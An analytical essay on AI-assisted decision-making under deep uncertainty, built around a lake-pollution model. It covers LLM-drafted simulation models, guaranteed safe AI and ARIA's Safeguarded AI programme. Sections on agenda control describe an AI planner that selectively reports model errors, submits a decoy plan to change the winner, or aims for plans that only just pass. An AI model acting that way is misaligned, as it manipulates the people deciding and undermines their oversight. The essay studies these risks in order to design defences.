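Pei and colleagues tested the drafting arrangement with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant. They gave it a problem in plain English and asked in turn for a formal specification, versions of that specification for different groups of people, a single model combining those versions, and a Python program. They checked the result at each stage and sent corrections until it was right.

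The researchers used two problems, the lake and an electricity market. In the market, a wind-power company bids against four other producers to supply electricity for each hour of the next day, and the model estimates the company's revenue. The researchers wrote a full description of each problem, with the equations and the status of every quantity, and a brief description of the market, closer to what a client might say at a first meeting. They ran each of these three cases four times.

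| Average over four runs | Lake, full description | Market, full description | Market, brief description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep uncertainties identified at first | 5 of 5 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Constants identified at first | 1 of 1 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Corrections needed to the specification | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Corrections needed to the program | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

With a full description, ChatGPT mostly had to sort the information it was given. Its main mistake on the lake problem was to treat the collapse threshold as a fixed number, when it depends on the removal rate and the recycling exponent.

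The brief description included an instruction to account for uncertainties but didn't name any. ChatGPT missed eight, namely the average and spread of each competitor's bid prices. It identified five of the six quantities that vary at random, so it accounted for variation in competitors' prices but not for the fact that the distributions of those prices were unknown. It also failed to produce the correct objective, because the brief description left out the penalty for delivering less electricity than promised.

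In the run that the paper describes in detail, the researchers sent three messages with the missing information about how demand worked, how the producers behaved and how the penalty worked. ChatGPT then added some uncertainties about long-term shifts in quantities that the researchers had treated as constant, and the researchers told it to remove them.

That last correction made sense in the experiment because the researchers wanted to reproduce a model they already had. But a company deciding whether to build a wind farm might care a great deal about long-term shifts in demand. The researchers also decided against using a slower version, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, partly because it kept adding components that the description didn't mention. On a new problem, some of those components could be important factors that everyone else had missed.

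The programs had errors too. In the lake program, ChatGPT miscoded the distribution of the random natural inflow. It also set bad limits for the collapse threshold search, so the program got the wrong answer under the standard settings. A third error made the program look for an uncertain quantity in the list of constants. Tests of individual functions caught all three errors, and fixing them took three more messages.

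The market programs accepted only part of a bid at the clearing price when supply exceeded demand. The researchers counted this as an error because they had described a market that accepts such bids in full. A real market operator might well accept only part of the last bid, so someone without the full description could easily have thought the code was correct.

After the corrections, the lake programs matched the standard version in EMA Workbench except for random variation in the inflow. *LLM-assisted initial problem conceptualization in decision-making under deep uncertainty* (Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2025) had reported similar results with ChatGPT-5 and slightly worse ones with other common models. The language models available in late 2026 are much more capable and probably make fewer coding errors.

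The main limitation is that the researchers knew the right answer before they started, and a better language model would not change that. They could tell when a specification was incomplete, and they had a working program to compare with the new one. Reviewers facing a new problem have neither advantage. The experiment therefore shows that ChatGPT can arrive at a known model with help, but it provides much less evidence about whether people can recognise a bad model of something nobody has modelled before.

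### Checking a model without the answer

Errors that produce plausible results are more dangerous than obvious ones. If a coding mistake made the natural inflow 50 times too large, the lake would collapse in every run and somebody would investigate. If a mistake halved the inflow from 0.02 to 0.01, the results would look normal. With a removal rate of 0.42, the most the town could emit without the lake collapsing would appear to rise from 0.0264 to 0.0364, and a plan near the new limit would make the real lake collapse.

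Some tests need only facts that people already know. Pei and colleagues checked that a collapsed lake stays collapsed if the regulator does nothing. A model without the recycling term fails this test, because its lake recovers within a few years. Reviewers and local specialists could write down a dozen such facts before they see a draft. For example, raising emissions should never make the water cleaner, and the model should reproduce any past algal blooms when given the emissions from those years. The AI system that wrote the model shouldn't be the only one writing the tests, because its tests may repeat any mistake it made about the lake.

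A diagram can make a missing relationship easier to see. *LAMDA* describes a method in which a language model turns a text into an *influence diagram*, with boxes for decisions, uncertainties and values, and arrows showing what affects what. The method checks the parts of the diagram and has the language model redo any that fail. On a new set of typical decision problems, it led to better decisions than language models alone or with step-by-step reasoning. *LAMDA* also tests the method on discussions in which groups of disease control experts planned for an imaginary pandemic.

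For the lake, one arrow should run from this year's pollution to the phosphorus that the sediment releases, and another from there to next year's pollution. A fisherman who can't read Python could notice if they were missing. The diagram doesn't show the strength or shape of an effect, so specialists still need to check the equations. *LAMDA* also deals with decisions where people can assign probabilities, and its diagrams include values, which this design leaves to the reviewers. People still have to review its output.

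### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious plan, *guaranteed safe AI*, for AI systems that could do serious harm. Each system would come with a proof that it will avoid certain outcomes, or at least a reliable limit on the probability of causing them. The guarantee requires three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model.

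These components correspond roughly to parts of the XLRM design.

| Guaranteed safe AI | In XLRM terms | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Relationships (R) and uncertainties (X) together | AI systems can draft it, and human experts audit it |
| Safety specification | Thresholds on the metrics (M), plus the robustness criterion | Ideally the public, through collective deliberation |
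| Verifier | The simulation that tests each plan | Software |
| The AI system's output | A plan, made up of levers (L) | The AI system |

A system can satisfy the specification completely, whereas it can always pursue more of a metric such as income. Once a plan meets a requirement to keep pollution below 0.3 with 99 percent probability, the planner gains nothing by doing better than required.

The verifier can also prove results for every future, including those that no stress test has covered. The earlier calculation of how much the lake can absorb is a small example. It shows that constant emissions of 0.017 are safe at every removal rate from 0.38 upwards, provided that the lake equation and the steady natural inflow are right.

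That proviso is why the world model has to be audited so carefully. A small, simple program can check a proof, so an untrusted AI system can be allowed to search for one. No such program can check whether an equation describes a real lake. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) therefore wants AI systems of about human ability to draft the models under expert supervision, with people reviewing every change.

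A model can pass the audit and still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the minimum probability that a plan is safe in that case. If the chance of the model failing in any one step is at most ε, a plan proved safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With a 1 percent chance of failure each year, the guaranteed probability of safety over a century is only 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Cutting the yearly chance to 0.1 percent raises it to about 90 percent.

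Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them. This is their reply to the possible objection that no model of a complicated world can ever be good enough. Their argument is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but any particular model may still be too inaccurate to use.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1. A causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, even if an AI system helped to write it. Level 4 requires a proof that the model follows from the laws of physics. A town can't derive its farmers' behaviour from physics, so level 3 is a realistic target for the lake model.

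Human behaviour is difficult to model even at level 3, because an accurate model of people may be too complicated for anyone to understand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the ways people might behave and requiring the plan to be safe under all of them. For instance, if farmers might exceed an emissions cap by up to 50 percent, a cap of 0.0264 is too high for a removal rate of 0.42. The town needs a cap of 0.0176, which keeps emissions to 0.0264 even if farmers exceed it by the full 50 percent. Reviewers can then discuss the range of possible behaviour without an exact model of it.

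Dalrymple, writing as davidad, had sketched a similar arrangement in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In this early draft, AI "modellers" write most of the world model and people do something closer to code review. Some modellers look for simulated events that the model allows but people would find very surprising. If the lake's recycling term were missing, they might show a hydrologist a simulation in which a heavily polluted lake is almost clean ten years after emissions stop. The hydrologist would probably be quicker to object to that result than to notice the missing term in the code.

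The draft also keeps a vote by the people affected, though guaranteed safe AI doesn't require one. A valid proof only shows that a plan meets the specification, so the lake town would still need its approval rule to choose between plans.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in late 2026

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has put £59 million into trying to build these tools through its Safeguarded AI programme. It originally planned to demonstrate the whole process in areas such as balancing electricity grids, and hoped to persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only inside systems of this kind.

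The programme has since cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI for the process. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than expected and seemed likely to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme later dropped the next round of projects on physical systems and moved its applications to cybersecurity.

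Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, moves £18 million into general tools for modelling and proof. It also describes a timely international agreement on the original process as less likely. By late November 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

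Cybersecurity is an easier place to start than a lake because a program's code can be inspected, so a model can match it very closely. A lake equation is a hypothesis about mud and algae. Ammann still lists ecology and climate among possible later uses, but says verification there may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Such a tool could find contradictions in the town's lake model, but the town would still need measurements and hydrologists to find out whether the model was right.

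Some of the programme's work on tools is directly relevant to reviewing R. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions behind those proofs. The programme is therefore developing ways for people to examine these, including software that looks for hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

### Value judgements inside the model

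Some of those assumptions are about what matters. In the run that Pei and colleagues describe, the lake model had two groups, a local community and an environmental regulator. The "local community" stood for industry and agriculture seeking economic benefits from activities that pollute, and included nobody who fished or swam. The two groups in the electricity model were the wind company and a regulator, with no group for the customers who pay for the power.

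The reviewers can't fully correct this by choosing good metrics, because a metric can only measure what the model represents. If the equation treats the lake as a single body of water, it can't give the pollution level at the swimming beach. The technical choice of whether to divide the lake into parts therefore also determines whose losses can appear in the results.

Values matter again when more than one equation fits the evidence. Suppose the town has measured the lake only while it was fairly clean, at pollution levels between 0.05 and 0.10. One hydrologist uses the lake equation with a removal rate of 0.42. Another uses a simpler model in which the lake removes 34 percent of its pollution each year and the sediment releases nothing.

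| | Lake equation | Simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| Net removal at pollution of 0.05 | 0.0185 | 0.0170 |
| Net removal at pollution of 0.10 | 0.0321 | 0.0340 |
| Result of emitting 0.03 a year | Collapses in year 53 | Settles at about 0.15 |

The two models differ by less than 10 percent over the range of the measurements, a gap that ordinary sampling errors could easily hide. Yet they lead to opposite conclusions about whether emissions of 0.03 are acceptable. Wrongly choosing the lake equation would cut farmers' income for no benefit, while wrongly choosing the simpler model would lose the lake. The choice depends partly on which mistake the town would rather risk, which a hydrologist has no special authority to decide.

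Dalrymple and colleagues would lean towards caution, since they want the world model to overestimate possible effects where feasible. That is sensible for a lake that can't recover, but the farmers bear the burden of that caution and should have a say in it. The reviewers could also require plans to pass under both equations, which gives the same protection and makes the disagreement visible.

Approval of the model therefore has two parts. Specialists independent of the planner can vouch for the code and for the parts of the model backed by good evidence. The reviewers decide the remaining choices themselves. The modeller should first list these choices for them in ordinary language, with the main alternative to each and how that alternative would change the results. For the lake, the list might have only three or four entries, such as whether to include the sediment and whether to treat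 the beach separately.

### Changing the model after plans arrive

Freezing the model for a round prevents most tampering, but somebody may find an error halfway through. Ignoring it would mean choosing a plan based on results known to be wrong. The planner studies the model closely, so it is well placed to find errors, but it has a reason to report only those whose correction would make its plans look better.

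Selective reporting can bias the model even when every report is true. Suppose the model contains two mistakes. One understates how much phosphorus the lake can absorb each year by 0.004, and the other overstates it by the same amount. They cancel out, so the model gives the correct limit on the town's emissions, 0.0264. If the planner reports only the understatement and the modeller corrects it, the limit rises to 0.0304. A plan with emissions of 0.03 would then pass, although it would destroy the lake.

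When the planner reports an error, the reviewers should have someone else look for errors that favour the planner's plans before they accept the correction. The modeller can then make all the corrections together and run every plan again. This takes longer than fixing one line of code, so it also discourages requests for trivial corrections.

A correction to R can also affect M. If new evidence shows that the recycling exponent is 4 rather than 2, the collapse threshold for a removal rate of 0.42 rises from 0.545 to about 0.87. A limit on final-year pollution that the reviewers based on the old threshold would then be stricter than they intended. To deal with this problem, davidad's draft calls for a record of each change to the model and of who has reviewed it or disagrees with it, and requires people's stated preferences to be updated when the underlying model changes. In the lake town,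 the reviewers would reconfirm their thresholds before voting.

Errors may also appear after the town adopts a plan. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend comparing the world model's predictions with events as they happen, and having a safe backup ready in case the two diverge. The town could agree in advance that if measured pollution exceeds the model's forecast by a set amount, it will cut emissions to 0.01 while the modellers look for the cause. The reviewers should choose that amount before the plan starts, because once the farmers face a cut in income, they will have a strong reason to dispute the measurements.

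## Asking AI systems for levers

Once the metrics, ranges and model are fixed for the round, the AI planner can look for better values for the levers people have listed, better rules for using those levers, or levers that nobody has listed.

### Numbers, rules and new levers

Suppose the lake's removal rate lies between 0.38 and 0.46, the natural inflow is a steady 0.02, and the lake has to survive throughout that range. If the town considers only constant emissions, the best level is 0.0176 a year. Ordinary optimisation software will find it in seconds, and searching further among constant levels won't improve on it.

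A better rule is for the town to raise emissions when pollution is below 0.20 and cut them when it is above. Under the lake equation, emissions then settle at about 0.0175 if the removal rate is 0.38, 0.0255 if it is 0.42 and 0.0335 if it is 0.46. The town doesn't need to know the rate in advance, because it can infer it from the lake's response.

A new lever can increase the amount of phosphorus the lake can safely absorb, which no schedule or rule for emissions could do. For example, harvesting water plants removes phosphorus from the lake. If that raised the removal rate from 0.38 to 0.42, the safe limit on constant emissions would rise by half, to 0.0264. But testing harvesting, like testing dredging, would first require a change to the equation.

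Yang, Baxi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models* that searching for numbers and searching for rules work best together. Their test case was a shop that reorders one product, where deliveries take several periods and customers who find the shelf empty go elsewhere. The standard rule is to order enough to bring the total in stock and on order up to a fixed target. They had a language model, DeepSeek V3, write new ordering rules as short programs. An optimiser tuned the numbers in each rule, a simulation calculated its cost, and the cheapest rules went back to the model as examples for the next round.

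Across 30 versions of the problem, the best rule after one round cost 17.5 percent less on average than the standard rule with its best target, and the best rule after ten rounds cost 30.0 percent less. The rules were readable. One never ordered more than 150 units, skipped orders below 20, and gave extra weight to deliveries due soon. The standard rule is fairly easy to beat because it can perform poorly when deliveries are slow. But three of the new rules, with their numbers retuned, still cut costs by about 22 percent on 10,064 new versions of the problem.

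Without the optimiser, DeepSeek V3 did far worse, even with twice as many rounds. Tuning only the final rule barely helped. For one demand pattern, it closed just 1.1 points of a 72.9-percentage-point gap, because the search had already discarded good rules whose initial numbers were poor. A town could make the same mistake by rejecting planted strips because the planner suggested 5 metres when 20 would have worked. The town should have software tune each proposal's numbers before anyone judges it. This may matter less with better models, since Gemini 3 Flash came close to its best results without the optimiser.

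The language model in this experiment had only one lever, the size of the order. It could not suggest finding a faster supplier.

### What the request should contain

A planner that receives only "protect the lake" has to guess what the town can afford, what it would refuse to do, and what it already does. A fuller request might look like this.

| Part | For the lake |
|---|---|
| Goals | Income, share of years below the threshold, and final-year pollution, with the reviewers' minimum for each |
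| Limits | The budget, the town's legal powers, and the highest emissions the factories can produce |
| Forbidden actions | Seizing farms, or sending dirty water to the village downstream |
| Baseline | The current emissions policy, with its results in every future |
| Form of a proposal | Who does what and when, a rule that software can run, a starting value and range for every number, and any change the model would need |

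The baseline lets reviewers see whether a proposal improves on current policy. It also stops the planner from presenting an existing policy as new.

The last row makes a proposal testable. Yang and colleagues asked for one new rule at a time, written as a program, with an initial value and upper and lower bounds for each adjustable number. Software discarded any program that it could not read or that used information the shop would not have. Rules for the lake need the same check. For example, nobody can follow the rule "Emit the most that the true removal rate allows", because nobody knows the true rate.

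Limits on what the planner may edit matter as much as the format. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise the rules of a simulated hospital. The model could change only the levers on a fixed list, such as staff bonuses and the weights in a performance score, and every rule had to be readable line by line. The simulated staff responded in their own interest, for instance by *up-coding*, or billing for a more serious condition than the patient has.

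When the goal was profit alone, the search raised the up-coding measure from 0.758 to 0.807. A mixed goal that rewarded funds and reputation and penalised unsafe care produced a program with no up-coding, half as many rejected patients as the profit-oriented baseline, and about three quarters of its funds. So the test itself has to penalise forbidden actions, or the search will use them.

The search contributed less to this than the comparison suggests. One of the programs the researchers supplied at the start already had no up-coding. The search lowered the rejection measure from that program's 0.058 to 0.033 but made waiting slightly worse. The language model acting as planner could also adjust some of the formulas for how staff respond, which are part of R in XLRM. These included how strongly billing staff react to the temptation to up-code, so part of the improvement may come from assuming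 better-behaved staff.

Proposals should also describe how people are likely to respond. In the same simulator, more auditing reduced up-coding but more than doubled the tendency to pick easy patients. Likewise, farmers who face a limit on runoff into the lake may spread their manure in the next valley.

Requests work better when specialists write them. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), language models drew up recommendations from reports, and a prompt written by subject experts consistently worked better than the alternative. Adding one worked example made the results worse. The hospital search, by contrast, needed a varied set of starting programs and failed with only neutral ones. A single example may lead a model to copy it, so a town that gives examples should probably give several that differ.

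### How good the options are

The most direct comparison of policy ideas from people and AI systems is small and already old. Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, removed the policy recommendations from ten papers in a leading Chinese journal on social security. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote new recommendations based on the rest of each paper. Three experts then ranked the two AI versions and the original without knowing which was which.

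DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine of the ten papers, and GPT-4o came last on nine. The experts found DeepSeek-R1's proposals more systematic, specific and inventive than the researchers', but weaker on cost, risk and ease of implementation. For low-paid delivery riders, it proposed calculating pension contributions on a reduced income base and putting self-service terminals at delivery stations for enrolment and claims. GPT-4o's ideas were vaguer. It recommended more care workers for disabled elderly people without addressing China's existing shortage of about three million.

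Several things limit this result. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 itself to condense the human recommendations from paragraphs into bullet points. Other experts checked that the meaning had survived, but some of the reasoning may have been lost. The experts also judged the proposals as written, and nobody tested whether they would work. A stress test could supply some of what was missing, since a simulation can calculate costs and risks if the model includes them.

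Today's models probably write better individual proposals, but it is less clear whether those proposals differ enough from one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 open-ended questions to more than 70 language models and found that each model repeated itself and that different models often gave very similar answers. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared the similarity of models' answers with that of people's answers, using software that scores how close two answers are in meaning, where 1 is the closest possible.

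| Pairs of answers to the same question | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From one model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the 2025 study's claim of convergence because answers to the same question resemble one another just by sharing a subject. Even among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8, the similarity that the 2025 study had treated as a sign of convergence. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increases variety, but they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

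Their objection is weaker against the multilingual figures, because the people answered the same questions as the models and still varied more. Prompting may not close this gap. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts designed to make models more creative. The prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models remained similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology. A lake town might receive twenty proposals for sensors and apps and none for changing who holds the fishing rights.

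None of these studies of variety concerns planning, and wording is a poor measure of how similar two plans are. "Pay farmers to emit less" and "fine farmers who emit more" read almost alike but put the cost on different people. Two plans can also sound different but produce the same emissions every year. Reviewers can measure variety better by simulating the proposals and checking whether they offer different trade-offs between the metrics.

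### Power without a vote

If a planner leaves out the fishing rights, even by accident, the effect on the town is the same as if it had removed them from the ballot. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) call this *agenda control* in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. In their RAND model, it is one of three ways AI can reduce people's power over collective decisions, along with removing people from decision-making roles and giving AI systems decision-making power.

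The model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. Its basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a group that can settle a choice if its members agree. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any member would leave it unable to settle the choice. If five people vote on the lake by majority, any three of them form a minimal coalition. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human. When the erosion is complete, a single minimal coalition decides everything.

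In the lake town, replacing two of the five reviewers with software would immediately change these numbers. An AI planner that writes every option would not change who holds the votes, since all five reviewers would still be human and any three could still approve a plan. But they could approve only what the planner had given them. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that AI evaluations also measure when systems shape the alternatives that reach decision makers.

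In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, since people would not know about the options that an AI system excludes. He suggests tracking how often people override the system's recommendations as one warning sign. But reviewers may approve every plan either because the planner is excellent or because they have never seen a better plan.

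### How far a proposer can go

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied the value of controlling proposals. In their model, an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If voters reject it, a fallback budget applies. The official wants the largest budget that will pass and knows what voters want.

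The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who wants emissions of 0.008 a year and likes a plan less the further its emissions are above or below that. The planner favours higher emissions, perhaps because its developers rewarded it for income. The lake survives at every emissions level discussed below for removal rates from 0.38 to 0.46, so the reviewer is only trading income against clearer water.

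If rejection would leave emissions at 0.006, the reviewer is 0.002 from the ideal and will accept anything no further away, up to 0.010. In general, when the fallback s is below the ideal r, the highest emissions the reviewer will accept are

r + (r − s) = 2r − s

| Emissions if the reviewer says no | Most the reviewer will accept |
|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 0.006 | 0.010 |
| 0.003 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0.016 |

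The worse the fallback, the more the planner can get. If rejecting the plan means closing every farm and factory, the planner can get twice the emissions the reviewer wants without lying, and the reviewer is right to accept the plan. If the fallback is at or above the reviewer's ideal, the planner can't push emissions any higher.

Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters can be better off if the official may raise some tax without asking them, because voters then no longer face the threat of having no service at all. They call this conclusion seemingly perverse. Oregon's school districts, for example, could levy a set amount without a vote, tied to their 1916 spending and growing by 6 percent a year. The model predicts that where this amount was less than the middle voter wanted, a smaller amount would lead voters to approve a larger budget.

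If the lake town stops all emissions until the reviewers agree, it gives the planner the most leverage, even though this looks like the safest interim policy for the lake. Emissions of 0.006 would also be safe and would give the planner much less leverage. The reviewers should set the interim policy along with the approval rule.

The approval rule also affects how high a value the planner can get. Suppose five reviewers have ideals of 0.006, 0.007, 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and the fallback is 0.003. Under majority rule, the planner needs the middle reviewer's approval and can get up to 0.013. If approval must be unanimous, it also needs the most cautious reviewer's approval and can get only 0.009. The drawback of unanimity is that one reviewer can block a plan that everyone else wants.

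This model assumes a single proposer making a single offer, whereas reviewers in the proposed design can ask for more plans. But the model also assumes that the proposer knows what voters will accept, and this is true of an AI planner because reviewers state their limits in the request. A planner that knows the minimum acceptable income and the maximum acceptable pollution can aim for plans that only just pass. Reviewers can reduce this problem by asking for the best possible plan on each metric, as well as plans that meet the limits.

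### A losing plan that changes the winner

A planner can also steer the choice by submitting a plan that nobody would pick. In the earlier table of invented plans, plan B was the minimax regret choice. The planner now submits plan D, which scores 0 in the first two futures and 10 in the third.

| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Largest regret before D | Largest regret with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
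| A | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 3 | **3** | 7 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | **6** |
| D | 0 | 0 | 10 | – | 10 |

Before plan D was added, the best result in Future 3 was plan C's 4, so plan B fell short by only 1. Now the best result is D's 10, and B falls short by 7. C falls short by 6 in both Future 1 and Future 3, so its largest regret is still 6 and it wins. D has the lowest average of the four plans and ties for the largest regret, but adding it switched the town's choice from B to C even though the results for B and C didn't change.

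Rules that score each plan only on its own results don't have this weakness. After D is added, A still has the best average and C still has the best worst case. The number of futures in which a plan passes a fixed threshold also stays the same.

Simply deleting D would be a mistake, though. If the town really could score 10 in Future 3, then plan B gives up 7 points there, and the reviewers might want to know. They should have the software report whether removing any losing plan would change the winner. If removing one would, they can ask whether the town could and would carry out that plan. Another remedy is to have a separate optimiser find the best attainable result in each future before the planner submits anything, and measure regret against that. The planner could then change the benchmark only by finding a better result, which should be rare unless it brings in a new lever.

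### Loosening the planner's hold on the agenda

Using several planners lets reviewers compare plans. In the setter example with no emissions as the fallback, a planner whose goal is to have its own plan chosen gains by offering 0.015 when its rival offers 0.016. The rival can then offer 0.014, and competition pushes both towards the reviewer's ideal of 0.008. This depends on both planners having that goal. If both are copies of one model that developers rewarded for income, neither gains by undercutting the other.

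The similarity scores suggest that different models also bring more variety than repeated requests to one model, but less than different people do, so several planners may still overlook the same levers. In Drexler's open agency, a filter discards most proposals before a person sees them, and whoever runs that filter has the control over the agenda that the planners have lost. The reviewers should keep the discarded proposals and have somebody read a random sample.

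People can add their own levers. As with objectives, they should write their list before they see the AI's. Boudreaux does the same with his own ideas because he worries he will tend to accept whatever a model gives him. Residents may know about an old drainage channel or a farmer who wants to retire, which would not be in any model's training data. AI could help them turn such knowledge into proposals. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) suggests that AI could give people at policy workshops better drafts to discuss and let them revise the options on the spot. But if everyone uses the same assistant, their proposals may start to resemble one another. *Prompting Democracy*, a field experiment on an Italian platform that opened in April 2026, compares proposals that citizens write alone to those they develop with an AI assistant, and examines how other users react.

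Another defence is to ask the planner for the whole set of trade-offs, as multi-objective RDM does, instead of a single recommendation. A reviewer who can see every emissions level from 0 to 0.016, with its income and pollution, will pick 0.008. The planner can no longer make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, although it can still omit a lever from the whole set. The bigger problem is how much the reviewer has to read. Shavazipour, Kwakkel and Miettinen (2025), in *Let decision-makers direct the search for robust solutions*, say that such methods have mostly stayed in academic case studies, partly because people struggle to follow so many trade-offs across so many futures, and partly because decision makers aren't involved in producing the solutions.

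*Interactive multi-scenario multi-objective robust optimization for decision-making under deep uncertainty* (2025) proposes letting decision makers steer the search, and demonstrates this on a polluted river shared by a city and a fishery. The two levers are the shares of pollution to remove at the city and at the fishery. The four objectives are water quality at the fishery, water quality in the city, the fishery's return on investment and the rise in the city's taxes.

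1. *Scope.* The decision maker sets a pass mark for each objective, such as at least 4 milligrams of dissolved oxygen per litre. Software generates 10,000 futures and calculates the best possible result in each.
2. *State wishes.* For six of the futures, the decision maker says what result they would like on each objective.
3. *Search.* An analyst finds up to four solutions that come close to those wishes.
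4. *Choose and repeat.* The decision maker puts promising solutions on a list, changes the wishes and goes round again.
5. *Test.* The analyst runs the listed solutions through all 10,000 futures and counts how often each one meets each pass mark.

The demonstration took three rounds and produced seven candidates. In the second round, the decision maker asked for a water quality of 15 in the city, although the best possible in any of the six futures was below 5. This in effect gave the city's water top priority in the search. Because the method counts passes instead of measuring regret, a plan like D could not have changed another plan's score.

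This kind of steering lets reviewers influence the options before they are complete, but it has limits. The search cannot add a lever, such as moving the fishery. If an AI planner took the analyst's place, it could still choose which four solutions to show. Shavazipour and colleagues say that the method needs trials on real problems, and they distinguish one decision maker from a group but don't settle how a group would use the method. A lake town would have to agree whose wishes the search should follow, or run it separately for the farmers and the fishing families and put both sets of candidates to the vote.

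## When a proposed lever changes the rest of the frame

An AI planner could suggest moving the fishery, an option that a search over fixed levers cannot produce. But the reviewers would then test that idea against metrics, ranges and a model that they wrote for other actions, and a new lever can have effects that none of these cover. The simulation still runs and reports a pass or a failure, so the reviewers get no warning that the test has left something out.

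A lever may work through a path that is missing from R. In 1973, a new treatment plant cut the phosphorus entering Minnesota's Shagawa Lake by 80 percent. The lake still lacked oxygen in 1981 because its sediment kept releasing phosphorus, according to a summary by Jacqui Meyers of the Australian research agency CSIRO. A model with a constant removal rate and no sediment would have predicted an eventual 80 percent drop in the lake's phosphorus.

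A lever may also cause a harm that is missing from M. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) gives the example of Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, where a new runway would add capacity but certainly make more noise. If the managers measured only the airport's share of European traffic, the results would omit the runway's effect on the neighbours.

Some levers introduce an uncertainty that is missing from X. When a city builds a desalination plant, its water supply starts to depend on the price of electricity, which hardly mattered while the city relied on rain.

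Finally, a lever may influence something classified under X as outside anyone's control. A water agency might list household demand as an uncertainty, then consider paying residents to replace their lawns, which would make demand depend partly on the agency's own decisions.

### A treatment for the lake

A book from the National Academies Press describes more than 25 ways to restore or improve a lake, and these vary widely in cost and effectiveness. Chemical treatments, for example, are practical only for small and medium-sized lakes because of their cost.

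Suppose the town has a small lake with a removal rate of 0.30, so the town can safely emit only 0.003 a year. The planner proposes a yearly chemical treatment that raises the rate to 0.42 and the safe limit to 0.026. The town could then earn almost nine times as much from polluting. In the simulation, pollution settles at about 0.21, far below the threshold of 0.545, and the plan passes.

Now suppose the treatment stops working after some years, perhaps because the supplier closes. The removal rate falls back to 0.30 and the threshold drops to 0.333. The lake equation gives these pollution levels for three possible responses.

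| Years after the failure | Town keeps emitting 0.026 | Town goes back to 0.003 | Town stops all emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.264 | 0.216 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.296 | 0.219 | 0.209 |
| 4 | 0.334 | 0.222 | 0.208 |

If the town keeps emitting, the lake passes its new threshold of 0.333 in the fourth year. The town has much less time than that to act, because this threshold assumes that no phosphorus arrives at all. With the natural inflow of 0.02, the threshold drops to about 0.218, and pollution exceeds that after one year. A town that samples the water once a year would discover the failure too late to save the lake, even by stopping all its emissions.

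Going back to the old safe limit doesn't work either. Emissions of 0.003 were safe when the lake was cleaner, but with pollution starting at 0.211, they raise it past 0.218 in the third year and past 0.333 in the eighteenth.

The usual measure of the lake's health would miss much of this. Kwakkel's (2017) program for EMA Workbench, *optimization_lake_model_dps.py*, calculates the threshold without the natural inflow. A reliability score based on that threshold would count the first three years after the failure as healthy, although the lake was already lost after the first year.

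Slightly lower emissions would give the town more time. At 0.025 a year, the treated lake settles at 0.19, and the town could keep emitting for a year after a failure and still save the lake by stopping. At 0.020 a year, the lake settles at 0.14, and the town would have four years. Giving up less than a quarter of the income therefore makes it far more likely that somebody will notice the failure in time.

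Reviewers using the original frame have no reason to look for this trade-off, because the frame has no entry for the treatment failing. It also has no entry for harm to fish, which would require a new metric and a new link in the model from the chemical's dose to the number of fish that survive it.

### When the removal rate stops being exogenous

Kwakkel's program lists the removal rate among the uncertainties (X), and its only levers shape the town's emissions rule. A modeller who adds the treatment as a lever but leaves the removal rate in X gets a misleading comparison. In the table below, the town emits 0.02 a year and the treatment costs 0.05 over the century, a figure invented for this example.

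| | Removal rate is 0.30 | Removal rate is 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Earns 0.35, lake collapses | Earns 0.35, lake survives |
| Treatment | Earns 0.30, lake collapses | Earns 0.30, lake survives |

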